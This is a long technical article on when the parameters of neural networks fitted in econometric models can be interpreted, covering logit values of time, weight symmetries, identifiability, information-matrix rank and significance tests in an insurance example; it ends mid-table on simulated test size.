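# Interpreting the parameter estimates of neural networks in econometric models

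## What econometricians read from a parameter, and what a network offers

Econometrics estimates economic relationships from data, and its results mostly come as parameters, which are numbers in an equation that each have an interpretation, such as the effect of a price on demand or the amount a commuter would pay to arrive ten minutes sooner. A neural network is also an equation, and its numbers are called weights. Estimating them, which is called training, brings the equation's output close to the observed outcome. Economists have fitted networks to stock prices, exchange rates, travel choices and brand choices since the late 1980s, and the networks often predict better than the standard models. However, a single weight usually has no meaning by itself.

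An analyst can still obtain economic quantities from a fitted network, but needs a method other than reading them directly from the parameters. Examining what an ordinary coefficient provides helps clarify what that method must provide.

### Reading a regression coefficient

The lecture slides *Introduction to Linear Regression* fit a straight line to test scores and class sizes in California school districts:

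TestScore = 698.9 − 2.28 × STR

STR is the number of students per teacher. The slope's negative sign means that larger classes go with lower scores. Its size is measured in points per additional student per teacher, so a district with one more student per teacher scores 2.28 points lower on average. The slope's standard error measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. The textbook chapter *Regression with a Single Regressor* reports a standard error of 0.52, calculated with a formula that stays valid when the scatter around the line differs across districts. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −3.3 to −1.3, well away from zero.

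None of this makes the slope a causal effect, because districts with large classes differ from others in many ways. *Analysis of the Test Score Data Set*, which uses the same 420 districts, adds two of these differences to the equation, the share of pupils still learning English and the share who qualify for a subsidised lunch. The class-size coefficient then shrinks to −1.00, with a standard error of 0.27. Both estimates summarise the data correctly, but only the second compares districts with the same shares of both groups.

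That second number is a marginal effect, the change in the predicted outcome per small change in one input, with the others held fixed. In a linear regression, the marginal effect equals the coefficient and is the same for every district, so econometricians get used to treating the two as the same. They differ in nonlinear models, including those that aren't neural networks.

### A logit, and the value of time

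Economists who study choices among options mostly start from the multinomial logit. Each option i has a utility Vᵢ, and the probability of choosing it is

Pᵢ = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

where the sum runs over the available options. A much-used example comes from a survey that Bierlaire (2017), in *Swissmetro*, describes: in March 1998, interviewers on trains between St. Gallen and Geneva collected data on how travellers would choose between the train, the car and the Swissmetro, a proposed underground magnetic-levitation line. The utility of each option is a constant plus β_time times its travel time plus β_cost times its cost, with time in hundreds of minutes and cost in hundreds of francs. From 6,768 choices, Bierlaire (2026), in *Estimation of a multinomial logit model*, obtained these estimates:

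| Parameter | Estimate | Robust standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, train | −0.701 | 0.083 |
| Constant, car | −0.155 | 0.058 |
| Constant, Swissmetro | 0 (fixed) | none |
| β_time | −1.278 | 0.104 |
| β_cost | −1.084 | 0.068 |

Both slopes are negative, as they should be. They are structural parameters, which means they have an interpretation in an economic model. β_time is the marginal utility of travel time, and β_cost is the marginal utility of spending. Utility has no natural unit, so neither estimate is very informative alone. Their ratio is the value of time, the money a traveller would pay to save a unit of time. Here it is 1.278/1.084 = 1.18 francs a minute, or about 71 francs an hour.

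A ratio of two estimates needs its own standard error. Write r for the ratio. The usual formula, the delta method, gives

SE(r) = √[var(β_time) + r² var(β_cost) − 2r cov(β_time, β_cost)] / |β_cost|

Most published tables omit the covariance, but *biogeme 2.6a* (Bierlaire, 2017) reports it as 0.0022 for this model. With it, the standard error is about 6 francs an hour, compared with more than 7 if the covariance is ignored, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 59 to 83 francs. Daly, Hess and de Jong (2011) showed that the delta method is exact for ratios like this one. They also warned against simulating the two coefficients and dividing, because the variance of the simulated ratio does not exist.

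Governments use such figures to decide what to build. Caltrans (2026), the California transport department, lists the US federal values as $21.80 an hour for local personal travel and $28.20 for travel between cities. Planners multiply the hours a project would save by values like these, so a bad estimate of the ratio can change whether a railway is built.

In a logit, the marginal effect of an option's travel time on the probability of choosing it is β_time Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ), so it depends on the traveller's starting probability as well as on the coefficient. Ten extra minutes on the train lower the probability of taking it by about 1.4 percentage points for a traveller who had a 13% chance of taking it, and by 3.2 points for one at 50%. Economists often prefer the elasticity, the percentage change in an outcome per one percent change in an input, because it has no units. The elasticity of a choice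 probability with respect to the option's own travel time is β_time × timeᵢ × (1 − Pᵢ), which is about −1.7 for the first traveller on a train journey of 150 minutes.

### Why one constant is zero

Bierlaire set the Swissmetro constant to zero instead of estimating it. Adding 5 to all three constants would raise every utility by 5 but leave the choice probabilities unchanged, so no amount of survey data could show which set of constants is right. Fixing one constant at zero removes this ambiguity.

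This is a problem of identification. The data identify a parameter if their distribution is compatible with only one value of it. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) asked whether an analyst who knew the whole population from which the sample came would then know the parameter. If not, no consistent estimator exists, meaning one that converges to the true value as the sample grows. Lewbel therefore argued that identification comes before estimation and testing.

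Some functions of a model's parameters can be identifiable even when the parameters themselves are not. Dufour and Hsiao (2007), in *Identification*, gave the example of a normally distributed variable with mean µ₁ − µ₂. Observations of it identify the difference, but infinitely many pairs (µ₁, µ₂) give that same difference. In general, they wrote, a function of the parameters is identifiable when it takes the same value at all parameter values that fit the data equally well. Much work with neural networks relies on this. The weights may be unidentifiable even though the function they produce, and any number computed from that function, is identified.

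### The network as a regression equation

Stripped of its biological vocabulary, a network with one hidden layer is a nonlinear regression. Kuan, in *Artificial Neural Networks*, wrote it for econometricians in this form:

f(x) = β₀ + Σₕ βₕ G(γₕ₀ + x′γₕ),  h = 1, …, q

Here x is the vector of explanatory variables, or "inputs". Each of the q hidden units takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant (the "bias", unrelated to statistical bias) and passes the result through a nonlinear function G. The output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the q results. With m inputs there are q(m + 2) + 1 weights. The class-size regression has 4 coefficients, whereas a network with the same three inputs and only four hidden units would have 21 weights.

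G is the activation function. The logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−a)), rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1, so a hidden unit acts like a soft switch; tanh has the same shape but runs from −1 to 1. Many newer networks use ReLU, which is zero for negative a and equal to a otherwise. With any of these functions, a network of this form with enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, a result known as universal approximation. Polynomials can do this too, but the number of terms they need grows exponentially with the number of inputs, while Kuan, citing work by Barron, reports that the growth for networks is linear.

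Unlike a regression coefficient, the weight γₕₖ from input k to hidden unit h is only one part of the input's marginal effect. Input k enters every hidden unit, so its marginal effect is the sum Σₕ βₕ γₕₖ G′(γₕ₀ + x′γₕ), which varies with x. No single term in this sum is "the effect of class size". A large γₕₖ may have little effect on the output because βₕ is tiny or because another unit cancels it.

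Some networks also connect the inputs straight to the output. These shortcut links add a linear term x′α to the formula, and the hidden units then pick up whatever a straight line misses. As Kuan pointed out, a linear regression is a network with shortcuts and no hidden units. Once hidden units are present, the marginal effect of an input is its α plus the sum above. Because the hidden units can also reproduce a nearly linear slope, the split between α and the sum is fragile, and it is risky to read α as the familiar coefficients with a separate nonlinear correction.

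### What the estimates estimate

The standard way to fit the equation is nonlinear least squares: choose the weights, collected in a vector θ, that minimise the average of [yₜ − f(xₜ; θ)]² over the sample. To see what this aims at, let θ* be the weights that would minimise the expected squared error in the whole population. That error splits into two parts:

E[y − f(x; θ)]² = E[y − E(y|x)]² + E[E(y|x) − f(x; θ)]²

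The first part is noise around the conditional mean E(y|x), the average outcome for given inputs, and the weights do not affect it. So θ* minimises the second part, and f(x; θ*) is the best approximation to the conditional mean by a network with q hidden units.

There need not be a "true" θ behind the data. Moving from three hidden units to four may change all the weights in θ*, even though the relationship being estimated is the same. The analyst usually chooses q from the data, for example with a criterion that trades fit against the number of weights. Linear regression has a similar limitation, since a straight line through a curved relationship is also only a best approximation. But the best line has one slope, in points per student, whereas a network's weights have no such units and are not unique, because renumbering the hidden units changes θ without changing f.

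Much of this econometric view goes back to Halbert White. White (1989), in *Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, argued that the procedures for training networks are statistical techniques and that statistical theory therefore applies to them. In another paper that year, White proved that back-propagation, the algorithm that adjusts the weights a little after each observation, gives consistent and asymptotically normal estimates of θ* if the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate. Consistency fails when the adjustments are of constant size, as is common in practice. Kuan and White (1994) reviewed networks for econometricians and presented a faster-converging version of the algorithm that matches nonlinear least squares in large samples. These theorems show that the estimates converge to θ*, but they do not give θ* an economic meaning. Kuan also warned that no convenient method guarantees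 that the search will end at the global minimum rather than a local one.

### Five things "interpretable" can mean

People often have different properties in mind when they call a network interpretable or deny that it is. In *A Neural-embedded Choice Model*, Han, Zegras and colleagues (2020) distinguished four uses of the word in research on travel and consumer choice, then proposed their own.

In the strictest sense, a model is interpretable only if each parameter has a meaning. Logit coefficients meet this test, but a network's weights do not. As the train example showed, a logit coefficient is a marginal effect on utility, not on the probability. A related test is whether the equation comes from theory. The logit follows from a theory of people maximising utility, while a network takes its shape from the data, so even a network that copied the true function perfectly would offer no theory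 of why people choose as they do. Han and colleagues thought neither test had much to do with whether a planner can use the model. That seems right for forecasting the response to a new toll, but somewhat hasty when the aim is to test the theory itself.

A third meaning of "interpretable" applies to models that are part logit and part network. Sifringer and colleagues, who built such a model in 2018, called it interpretable if it recovers the true coefficients of the variables in the logit part. One can check this, at least on simulated data, where the true coefficients are known. Han and colleagues objected that the network part can still produce absurd answers, and that the modeller decides rather freely which variables go in which part.

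Most claims of interpretability rest on the fourth meaning, that one can derive economic indicators such as elasticities and values of time from the model. Networks satisfy this easily. A multinomial logit is a network without a hidden layer, as Bentz and Merunka observed in 2000. In a larger network, the numbers that enter the final choice formula still serve as utilities, so one can differentiate them to get the indicators. But the indicators may be nonsense. Wang and Zhao found in 2018 that a single trained network could imply that a higher price makes an option more popular, and could yield values of time that were negative, zero or infinite. They got reasonable figures only after averaging over many trained networks or over the whole population.

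Han and colleagues therefore added a condition. They define a model as interpretable if it gives credible answers to "what if" questions at the disaggregated level, which covers both the single trained model and the individual traveller. Credible answers are consistent with prior knowledge, for instance that demand does not rise with cost. This condition is hard for a plain network to meet, and it suits a planner who has to know how one group of commuters will react.

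Credibility is a weaker test than it may sound. The Swissmetro logit passes easily because it applies one negative cost coefficient to everybody, yet it also gives students and executives the same value of travel time, 71 francs an hour. The test rules out absurd estimates but not plausible ones that are wrong. And if the modeller forces the cost effect to be negative, as Han and colleagues do in their hybrid of network and logit, the sign is no longer a finding.

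### Naming the quantity first

Before fitting anything, then, the analyst should write down which quantity the network is supposed to deliver.

If the parameter of interest is a weight, the analyst has to show that the data identify it, which is seldom possible without restrictions. An effect, such as a marginal effect or an elasticity, is a far easier target. It is computed from the network's input-output function, so it is the same for every set of weights that gives that function. The analyst must build a structural parameter, such as the marginal utility of money, into the network's design, because training alone does not tie it to any particular place in the network. The same goes for a latent variable, an unobserved quantity such as a household's attitude to risk, which the network is meant to compute between inputs and outputs. The analyst must also fix the latent variable's sign and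 scale, since it can be reversed or rescaled without changing the predictions.

The same economic quantity can fall under two of these headings. If an analyst computes a value of time from a plain network as a ratio of two derivatives, it is an effect and may be wrong in the ways Wang and Zhao found. If the analyst instead gives time and cost their own coefficients in the utility, the value of time is a ratio of structural parameters and depends on that utility being correctly specified.

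## Checking whether the weights are identified

An analyst who wants to interpret a weight has to show that no other value of it would fit the data equally well. In a neural network there are always some alternatives. Most do no harm, and a convention removes them, much as fixing one constant at zero did in the Swissmetro logit. Others leave a weight with no value that any amount of data could reveal. A small network is enough to show both:

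f(x) = 1 + 2 tanh(0.5x₁ − x₂) + 3 tanh(x₁)

The network has two inputs, two hidden units and nine weights. The weights are the output constant 1, the output weights β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 3, the input weights (0.5, −1) and (1, 0), and a constant of zero inside each hidden unit.

### Eight sets of weights for one function

The order of the two hidden units is arbitrary. Writing the term 3 tanh(x₁) first changes β₁ from 2 to 3 and leaves the function alone. The signs are arbitrary too. Since tanh(−a) = −tanh(a), the first term also equals −2 tanh(−0.5x₁ + x₂). Two orders and two possible signs for each unit make 2! × 2² = 8 sets of weights:

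| β₁ | (γ₁₁, γ₁₂) | β₂ | (γ₂₁, γ₂₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.5, −1) | 3 | (1, 0) |
| −2 | (−0.5, 1) | 3 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0.5, −1) | −3 | (−1, 0) |
| −2 | (−0.5, 1) | −3 | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 2 | (0.5, −1) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | −2 | (−0.5, 1) |
| −3 | (−1, 0) | 2 | (0.5, −1) |
| −3 | (−1, 0) | −2 | (−0.5, 1) |

A network with H hidden units has H! × 2^H equivalent weight vectors. Reed and Marks (1999) calculated in *Neural Smithing* that this is about 3.7 billion for ten units. For a network with several hidden layers, the total is the product of the counts for each layer.

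Logistic units have the same symmetry, except that a sign flip also changes the output constant, because G(a) = 1 − G(−a). In logistic form the example is −4 + 4G(x₁ − 2x₂) + 6G(2x₁). Flipping the sign of the first unit gives 0 − 4G(−x₁ + 2x₂) + 6G(2x₁), so the constant also depends on an arbitrary choice of sign.

ReLU units do not allow this sign change, but their weights can be rescaled without changing the output. For any positive c, β max(0, a) equals (β/c) max(0, ca). So 2 max(0, 0.5x₁ − x₂) is the same as 0.02 max(0, 50x₁ − 100x₂), and an input weight of −100 is not evidence of a strong effect.

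These symmetries cause problems when someone combines several training runs. Suppose one run ends at the weights in the first row of the table and another at those in the second. Averaging the weights gives β₁ = 0 and γ₁ = (0, 0), which is the function 1 + 3 tanh(x₁). This function doesn't depend on x₂, although both runs found the same effect of x₂. The symmetries also distort bootstrap standard errors, which come from refitting the model to resampled data. If β₁ is 2 in half of the refits and −2 in the other half, its standard error is about 2, no matter how precisely the data determine the function.

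### Choosing one set by convention

The remedy is a normalisation, a rule that picks one member of each group of equivalent weights. One rule from the 1990s flips units where needed to make their constants positive, then sorts the units by their constants. It doesn't work in the example, because both constants are zero. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) gives a more thorough algorithm for tanh networks with one hidden layer. The algorithm removes superfluous units, makes the input weights positive, and then sorts the units by input weight, using the constants to break ties. If the analyst uses the weight on x₁ for the signs and the sorting, every row of the table becomes 1 + 3 tanh(x₁) + 2 tanh(0.5x₁ − x₂).

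For ReLU units the rule also has to fix the scale, for instance by giving each unit's input weights a length of one.

Normalising after training is better than normalising during it. Reed and Marks warned that confining the search to one region of the weights could create extra poor local minima at the region's edge, and would gain nothing because all the regions are equivalent. It is also safer to base the normalisation rule on a weight that is clearly nonzero in every run. If the rule uses the sign of the weight on x₁, and the true weight is close to zero, sampling noise will determine the sign and the normalised weights will jump between two distant values from one sample to the next.

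Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, does not identify the weights. Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993), in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, showed that the equivalent copies of the best weights all lie on the same sphere around zero. In the example, all eight copies have a sum of squares of 16.25, so they incur the same penalty. With ReLU units, the penalty does select a scale, at which each unit's output weight equals in size the length of its input weight vector. But that scale results from the penalty and gives no information about the data.

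### Superfluous units

Now suppose the analyst does not know that two units suffice and fits three. The network can copy the second unit and divide its output weight between the copies:

3 tanh(x₁) = c tanh(x₁) + (3 − c) tanh(x₁)

This holds for every c. The two output weights may be 1 and 2, or 100 and −97, and both pairs fit any sample equally well because only their sum is identifiable. Weight decay would give 1.5 and 1.5, but this equal split comes from the penalty and is not a finding about the individual weights.

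Besides splitting, there are two other ways a unit can be redundant. The third unit could have an output weight of zero, in which case its input weights can take any value, or it could have input weights of zero, which makes it a constant that trades off against the output constant. Farrugia-Roberts, building on a 1992 paper by Sussmann, lists the signs of redundancy in a tanh network: an output weight of zero, input weights that are all zero, or two units whose input weights and constants are the same or exactly opposite. If none of these holds, the network is minimal, meaning that no smaller one gives the same function. If any of them does, the equivalent weights form a single connected set, so training can move through it without changing the fit.

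The usual standard errors then break down. They come from inverting the information matrix, which measures how sharply the data distinguish nearby values of the weights. With normal errors of variance σ² it is

I(θ) = E[∇f ∇f′] / σ²

where ∇f holds the derivative of the network's output with respect to each weight. When unit 3 is a copy of unit 2, the derivatives with respect to their output weights are both tanh(x₁). This is the same problem as entering one regressor twice in a linear regression. The derivatives for the input weights are proportional in the same way, so the matrix for the three-unit network has 13 rows but a rank of only 9. It is singular, which means it has no inverse.

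Fitted units are rarely exact copies of each other, so software can often invert the matrix, but it then reports enormous standard errors. If the analyst adds weight decay to the matrix before inverting it, the standard errors may no longer be large enough to reveal the problem.

The theory behind the standard errors also fails, so a better inversion routine would not help. Rynkiewicz (2010), in *Asymptotic law of likelihood ratio for multilayer perceptron models*, studied data generated by a network with a given number of hidden units. If the analyst fits exactly that number, the likelihood ratio, which compares the fit of two models, follows a chi-square distribution in large samples. With too many units, it converges instead to the supremum of a squared Gaussian process, roughly the largest of a family of correlated chi-square variables. This result assumes bounded weights. Fukumizu had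 shown that without bounds the statistic can grow with the logarithm of the sample size, in which case no fixed critical value is correct.

The analyst can still choose the number of units. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) balances fit against a penalty for each weight that grows with the logarithm of the sample size. In *Consistent estimation of the architecture of multilayer perceptrons*, Rynkiewicz (2008) pointed out that the textbook justification for BIC assumes an invertible information matrix, then proved that suitable criteria of this kind select the right number of units even without that assumption. The penalty must grow without limit, but more slowly than the sample size, which rules out a fixed penalty per weight such as Akaike's.

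These proofs assume that a finite network generated the data, which is hardly ever true of economic data. When it is not true, an extra unit usually improves the approximation slightly, so the unit is almost but not strictly superfluous, and the information matrix is nearly singular. Kuan also cites evidence that a network chosen by BIC may not forecast well. This matters less for interpreting the weights, where BIC's preference for small networks is an advantage.

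### Testing whether a unit belongs

An alternative is to test whether a unit's output weight is zero, but standard econometric tests do not apply here, as Kuan notes. In the example, under the null hypothesis β₁ = 0, the first unit's input weights and constant drop out of the model, so they have no true values to estimate.

Training searches over the input weights for whichever unit best fits the sample, noise included. This resembles trying many regressors unrelated to the outcome and reporting only the largest t-statistic. With 20 independent regressors, the chance that at least one passes a 5% test is about 64%. A t-statistic of 2.1 on β₁ is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be in a linear regression. Wald tests of several weights at once have the same problem.

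Things get worse when the null hypothesis is that the whole relationship is linear. Take a network with direct links from inputs to output and one hidden unit:

y = α₀ + x′α + β tanh(x′γ) + error

The model is linear if β = 0, and then γ is not identifiable. It is also linear if γ = 0, and then β is not identifiable, because tanh(0) = 0 and the hidden unit is zero for any β. Cho, Ishida and White (2014) call this the twofold identification problem, and a valid test has to allow for both routes to linearity at once. The second route is mathematically awkward because the hidden unit is approximately β(x′γ) − β(x′γ)³/3 near γ = 0. The linear term merges with x′α, so nonlinearity can be detected only through the cubic term. The fit depends on the square of that term, which is of sixth order in γ.

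Cho and colleagues used a sixth-order expansion to derive the distribution of a quasi-likelihood ratio test under the null hypothesis. They also concluded that Hansen's 1996 weighted bootstrap, which simulates that distribution, can supply the critical values. An econometrician can therefore test properly whether a relationship is nonlinear, but the test does not determine the value of γ.

### When the weights are unique

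Once superfluous units are removed, the theory is more encouraging about identifying the weights than the reputation of neural networks suggests. Sussmann proved that in a minimal tanh network with one hidden layer, two sets of weights give the same function only if swaps and sign flips turn one into the other. The example is minimal, so the table above is complete. For tanh networks with several layers, Chen and colleagues showed that swaps and sign flips generate all the symmetries that act smoothly on the whole space of weights. Fefferman and Markel (1993), in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, proved that, technicalities aside, knowing such a network's output for every input is enough to determine its weights and its number of layers and units.

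No econometrician knows the output at every input. In *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*, Grohs and Trödler (2026) proved two results that are closer to practice. The derivatives of the output with respect to the weights of a tanh network are linearly independent exactly when the network has none of the redundancies listed above. For such a network, the output at 2P + 1 points, where P is the number of weights, determines the weights up to swaps and sign flips. In the example, that is 19 points. Almost any choice of points will do, but the observations must be free of noise. With noise, the error in the recovered function can be many times the error in the data, and the theorem gives no general limit on that multiple.

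The theorem also requires inputs that vary continuously, but economic data contain many dummy variables. Suppose x₁ is a dummy, such as whether a traveller owns a car. Then 3 tanh(x₁) and 2.37 tanh(2x₁) have the same value for every person in the population, because both are 0 when x₁ = 0 and about 2.28 when x₁ = 1. The data therefore cannot identify the second unit's weights, even though the network is still minimal as a formula.

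Even when the weights are unique in theory, the data may not be able to tell two sets of weights apart. Over the range from −3 to 3, the functions 200 tanh(0.01x) and 100 tanh(0.02x) never differ by more than about 0.005, although both run from roughly −6 to 6. When its argument is small, tanh is almost a straight line, so the data determine the product of the two weights well but barely determine either weight separately. The statistical notebook *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) conjectures that networks have continuous families of equivalent weights, like the rotations that make factor models ambiguous, and gives this as a reason not to interpret single units. Sussmann's theorem rules out exact families of that kind for minimal tanh networks, but the conjecture seems right as a description of what happens when the units are nearly linear.

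The weights of a ReLU network can be unique at most up to swapping hidden units within a layer and rescaling their weights. The network's function consists of linear pieces that meet at kinks, and each kink lies where a hidden unit switches on or off. The location of the kink determines that unit's input weights, apart from their scale. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) applies this reasoning to a deep network layer by layer and gives a sufficient condition for the weights to be unique up to swapping and rescaling. Under that condition, any network that predicts noiseless data perfectly must have the true weights, again up to swapping and rescaling.

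Some ReLU networks fail such conditions. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick found that certain weights have further, hidden symmetries, but proved that others have none, provided no layer is narrower than the input. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) covers a much wider class, networks whose input layer and hidden layers each have at least two units. In that class, the number of quantities the function can determine is the number of weights minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit's scale is arbitrary. These arbitrary scales also make the information matrix of a ReLU network singular even when every unit is needed, as a lemma in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) confirms.

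### Why flexible models lose identification

Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, showed that, in one respect, no model can have both the flexibility of a network and the identification of a logit. They first proved that if the average of y depends on x, the best-fitting network of any given size predicts y better than a constant does. This holds for S-shaped activation functions when x is continuous, and for ReLU if the last hidden layer has at least two units.

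They then proved a partial converse for smooth parametric models that can produce a constant function. If the parameters are identifiable at that function, meaning that the information matrix is invertible and similar functions have similar parameters, there is some relationship that the model misses completely. For example, if y = x² and x is symmetric around zero, the best line in a linear regression is flat. A logit similarly misses choice probabilities that rise equally on both sides of zero.

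Adding a constant and an output weight to a one-variable logit turns it into a network with one hidden unit and removes the blind spot. But it also removes identification at the constant function, because the unit's other parameters can take any value when the output weight is zero. The test of β₁ = 0 went wrong at this same point. The theorem concerns only this point, so it does not imply that the weights are ambiguous when the relationship is strong. It also describes the best fit in the whole population, so it does not guarantee that a network will detect a weak relationship in a sample of 420 school districts.

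### What happens in actual fits

Experiments are less encouraging than the uniqueness theorems. Curry and Morgan (2006), in *Model selection in neural networks*, tested whether the best-fitting weights are unique and concluded that they probably are not. They found this with both back-propagation and a derivative-free direct search, so the training algorithm is unlikely to be the cause. Significance tests on the weights could be indeterminate, so they were little help in choosing the number of layers or units.

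Curry and Morgan also argued on theoretical grounds that functional relationships between the weights are almost inevitable. If this means exact relationships, it is too strong for minimal tanh networks, because Grohs and Trödler have since proved the derivatives independent. Near-relationships can still occur, however. For example, 200 tanh(0.01x) and 100 tanh(0.02x) are almost equal when x is small. In a finite sample, near-relationships cause much the same problems as exact ones.

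*Functional Equivalence and Geometric Diversity in Neural Network Approximations* (Anuragine and Jagadeesan, 2026) supports the practical conclusion. It addresses the same question as Curry and Morgan but does not repeat their tests. Anuragine and Jagadeesan fitted networks with one or more hidden layers to a few elementary functions, with and without noise. They found large groups of networks that had very different weights but indistinguishable functions. The effective rank was consistently low, meaning that the fit depended on far fewer combinations of weights than the networks had weights. Some of this redundancy is expected because elementary functions need few units, but an applied researcher who picks a network larger than the problem needs will often be in the same position.

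### Four checks before reading a weight

1. Find the smallest adequate network. Fit networks with one hidden unit, then two, and so on, and keep the one with the best BIC. Remove any unit that is constant, has an output weight near zero or nearly duplicates another unit, and then train again.
2. Normalise the order and signs of the units, and their scale if they are ReLU units. Apply the same rule to every training run and every bootstrap sample.
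3. Check the rank of the information matrix. Calculate the derivative of each fitted value with respect to each weight, put the derivatives in a matrix with one row per observation, and rescale the columns to equal length. The rank should equal the number of weights for a tanh network, and that number minus the number of hidden units for a ReLU network. Singular values close to zero beyond that point mean that some weights can move together without changing the fit.
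4. Train from many random starting points, and compare the errors, the fitted values and the normalised weights of the best runs.

The fourth check separates three problems that look alike. Runs with clearly different errors have stopped at different local minima, and those with larger errors can be discarded. If the errors and fitted values agree across runs but the normalised weights differ, the weights are unidentifiable or nearly so, though quantities calculated from the fitted function are still usable. If the errors agree but the fitted values differ, particularly at input values that matter for the question, the data do not determine even the function, and a marginal effect calculated from any single run is unreliable too.

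If a network passes all four checks, its weights have a definite meaning within its formula, but an econometrician usually wants more than that. In the example, the normalised weight on x₂ in the unit 2 tanh(0.5x₁ − x₂) is −1, and enough continuous data would identify it. But the marginal effect of x₂ on the outcome changes from −2 when both inputs are zero to almost zero when x₂ is large and x₁ is zero.

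## Reading the weights of a small network

A network that has few hidden units and passes those checks is close to an ordinary nonlinear regression, so its weights can have standard errors and p-values. *Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks* (McInerney and Burke, 2026) gives a procedure for calculating them and uses simulations to test when the results are reliable.

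### From the fit to a p-value

The procedure needs a small network to start from. McInerney and Burke (2022), in *A Statistical-Modelling Approach to Feedforward Neural Network Model Selection*, search for the network with the lowest BIC. They first choose the number of hidden units with all the inputs included, then drop inputs one at a time as long as the BIC falls, and finally try adding or removing single units and inputs. They fit every candidate from several random starting points.

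The analyst then estimates the weights by maximising the log-likelihood minus λ times the sum of the squared weights, leaving the constants out of the sum. This ridge penalty is another name for weight decay. McInerney and Burke fix λ at 0.01 to stabilise the estimates, not to improve the predictions. The covariance matrix of the estimates comes from a "sandwich" formula:

V = (J + 2λI)⁻¹ J (J + 2λI)⁻¹

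J is the information matrix calculated from the sample, and I is the identity matrix. If λ is zero, V is J⁻¹, as in any maximum likelihood problem. V measures sampling variation but not the bias towards zero that the penalty causes. At λ = 0.01 this bias is small for weights that the data determine well.

To test a single weight, the analyst divides its square by its variance and compares the result with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, whose 5% critical value is 3.84. Each input has one weight per hidden unit, so testing whether an input matters requires testing all its weights together. The joint test statistic is γₖ′Vₖ⁻¹γₖ, where γₖ is the vector of weights leaving input k and Vₖ is its block of V. Its degrees of freedom are roughly the number of hidden units, or slightly fewer because of the penalty. Chi-square theory of this kind requires a network without superfluous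 units, as Rynkiewicz showed for the likelihood ratio.

The joint test mostly avoids the problem with testing a unit's output weight. If input k has no effect, the hidden units still depend on the other inputs, so the remaining weights keep their true values. The exception is a unit that depends on input k alone, like 3 tanh(x₁) in the earlier example. Without x₁, this unit is a constant, and its output weight has no true value.

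### The insurance network

McInerney and Burke's example uses data on 1,338 people with US medical insurance. The outcome is the year's medical charges in thousands of dollars. They measured prediction error by five-fold cross-validation, fitting the model to four fifths of the sample and predicting the rest, in rotation. Linear regression had a root mean squared error of 6.107, and a network with two hidden units had 4.634. More units brought no further improvement, so they kept two. The network has 21 weights, compared with 9 coefficients in the regression. These are the weights from the inputs to the hidden units, with an asterisk where a weight differs from zero at the 5% level:

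| Input | Joint p-value | Weight to unit 1 | Weight to unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker | < 0.001 | 1.78* | 14.54* |
| bmi | < 0.001 | 0.02 | 3.49* |
| Age | < 0.001 | 0.65* | 0.06 |
| Children | 0.001 | 0.12* | −0.22 |
| Region: south-west | 0.016 | −0.22* | 0.13 |
| Region: south-east | 0.080 | −0.16* | 0.10 |
| Sex (male) | 0.101 | −0.11* | 0.06 |
| Region: north-west | 0.415 | −0.08 | 0.19 |

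The weights on age, bmi (body mass index) and children are per standard deviation, whereas those on smoker, sex and region are for a change in a dummy from 0 to 1. The direction of an effect depends on the signs of both the input weight and the unit's output weight. For example, age has a positive weight in unit 1, so charges rise with age through that unit only if its output weight is also positive.

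Bmi acts strongly through unit 2, where its weight is 3.49, but hardly at all through unit 1, where its weight is 0.02. A logistic unit goes from 12% to 88% of its maximum output as its weighted sum rises from −2 to 2. In unit 2, this takes an increase in bmi of little more than one standard deviation, so the unit's output rises fairly sharply with bmi. The small weight in unit 1 therefore doesn't mean that bmi is unimportant in the network.

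Smoking enters both units. In unit 2, its weight of 14.54 shifts the weighted sum as much as 4.2 standard deviations of bmi would. Unit 2 therefore switches on at very different values of bmi for smokers and non-smokers, and both values can hardly lie within the observed range. McInerney and Burke's plots of the fitted effects show that smoking raises charges much more for people with a high bmi. This suggests that unit 2 is off for nearly all non-smokers and comes on for smokers as their bmi increases. The linear regression has no interaction terms, so it does not capture how the effect of smoking varies with bmi.

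If that reading is right, the figure 14.54 is much less precise than it looks. If the weight were 20 and the unit's constant 5.46 lower, the sum would be unchanged for every smoker and further below zero for non-smokers. The unit is already off for non-smokers, so the fit would barely change. The data therefore show that the weight is large, but its exact size probably depends a good deal on the penalty.

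Sex has a significant weight in unit 1, but its joint p-value is 0.101. With two degrees of freedom, that p-value corresponds to a statistic of about 4.6, which is above the critical value for one weight (3.84) but below the one for two (5.99). The joint test has a higher critical value because a large estimate is more likely to occur by chance among two weights than in one. The joint result is therefore the one to report for sex, and it agrees with the linear regression, where sex is also not significant (p = 0.693).

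The joint tests also depend somewhat on the size of the network. McInerney and Burke repeated them with three, four and five hidden units. BMI, children and smoking were significant every time, but age was not significant in the network with four units.

### When the tests keep their size

A 5% test keeps its size if it rejects a true null hypothesis in about 5% of samples. McInerney and Burke checked this with data from artificial networks with six inputs, of which either five or three had an effect. They fitted networks with the correct number of hidden units to 1,000 samples per design. The joint test rejected a true "no effect" hypothesis this often:

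| Hidden units | Inputs with an effect | n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5.0% | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 5.5% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 5 | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 3 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| 6 | 5 | 5.3% | 6.4% | 3.5% |
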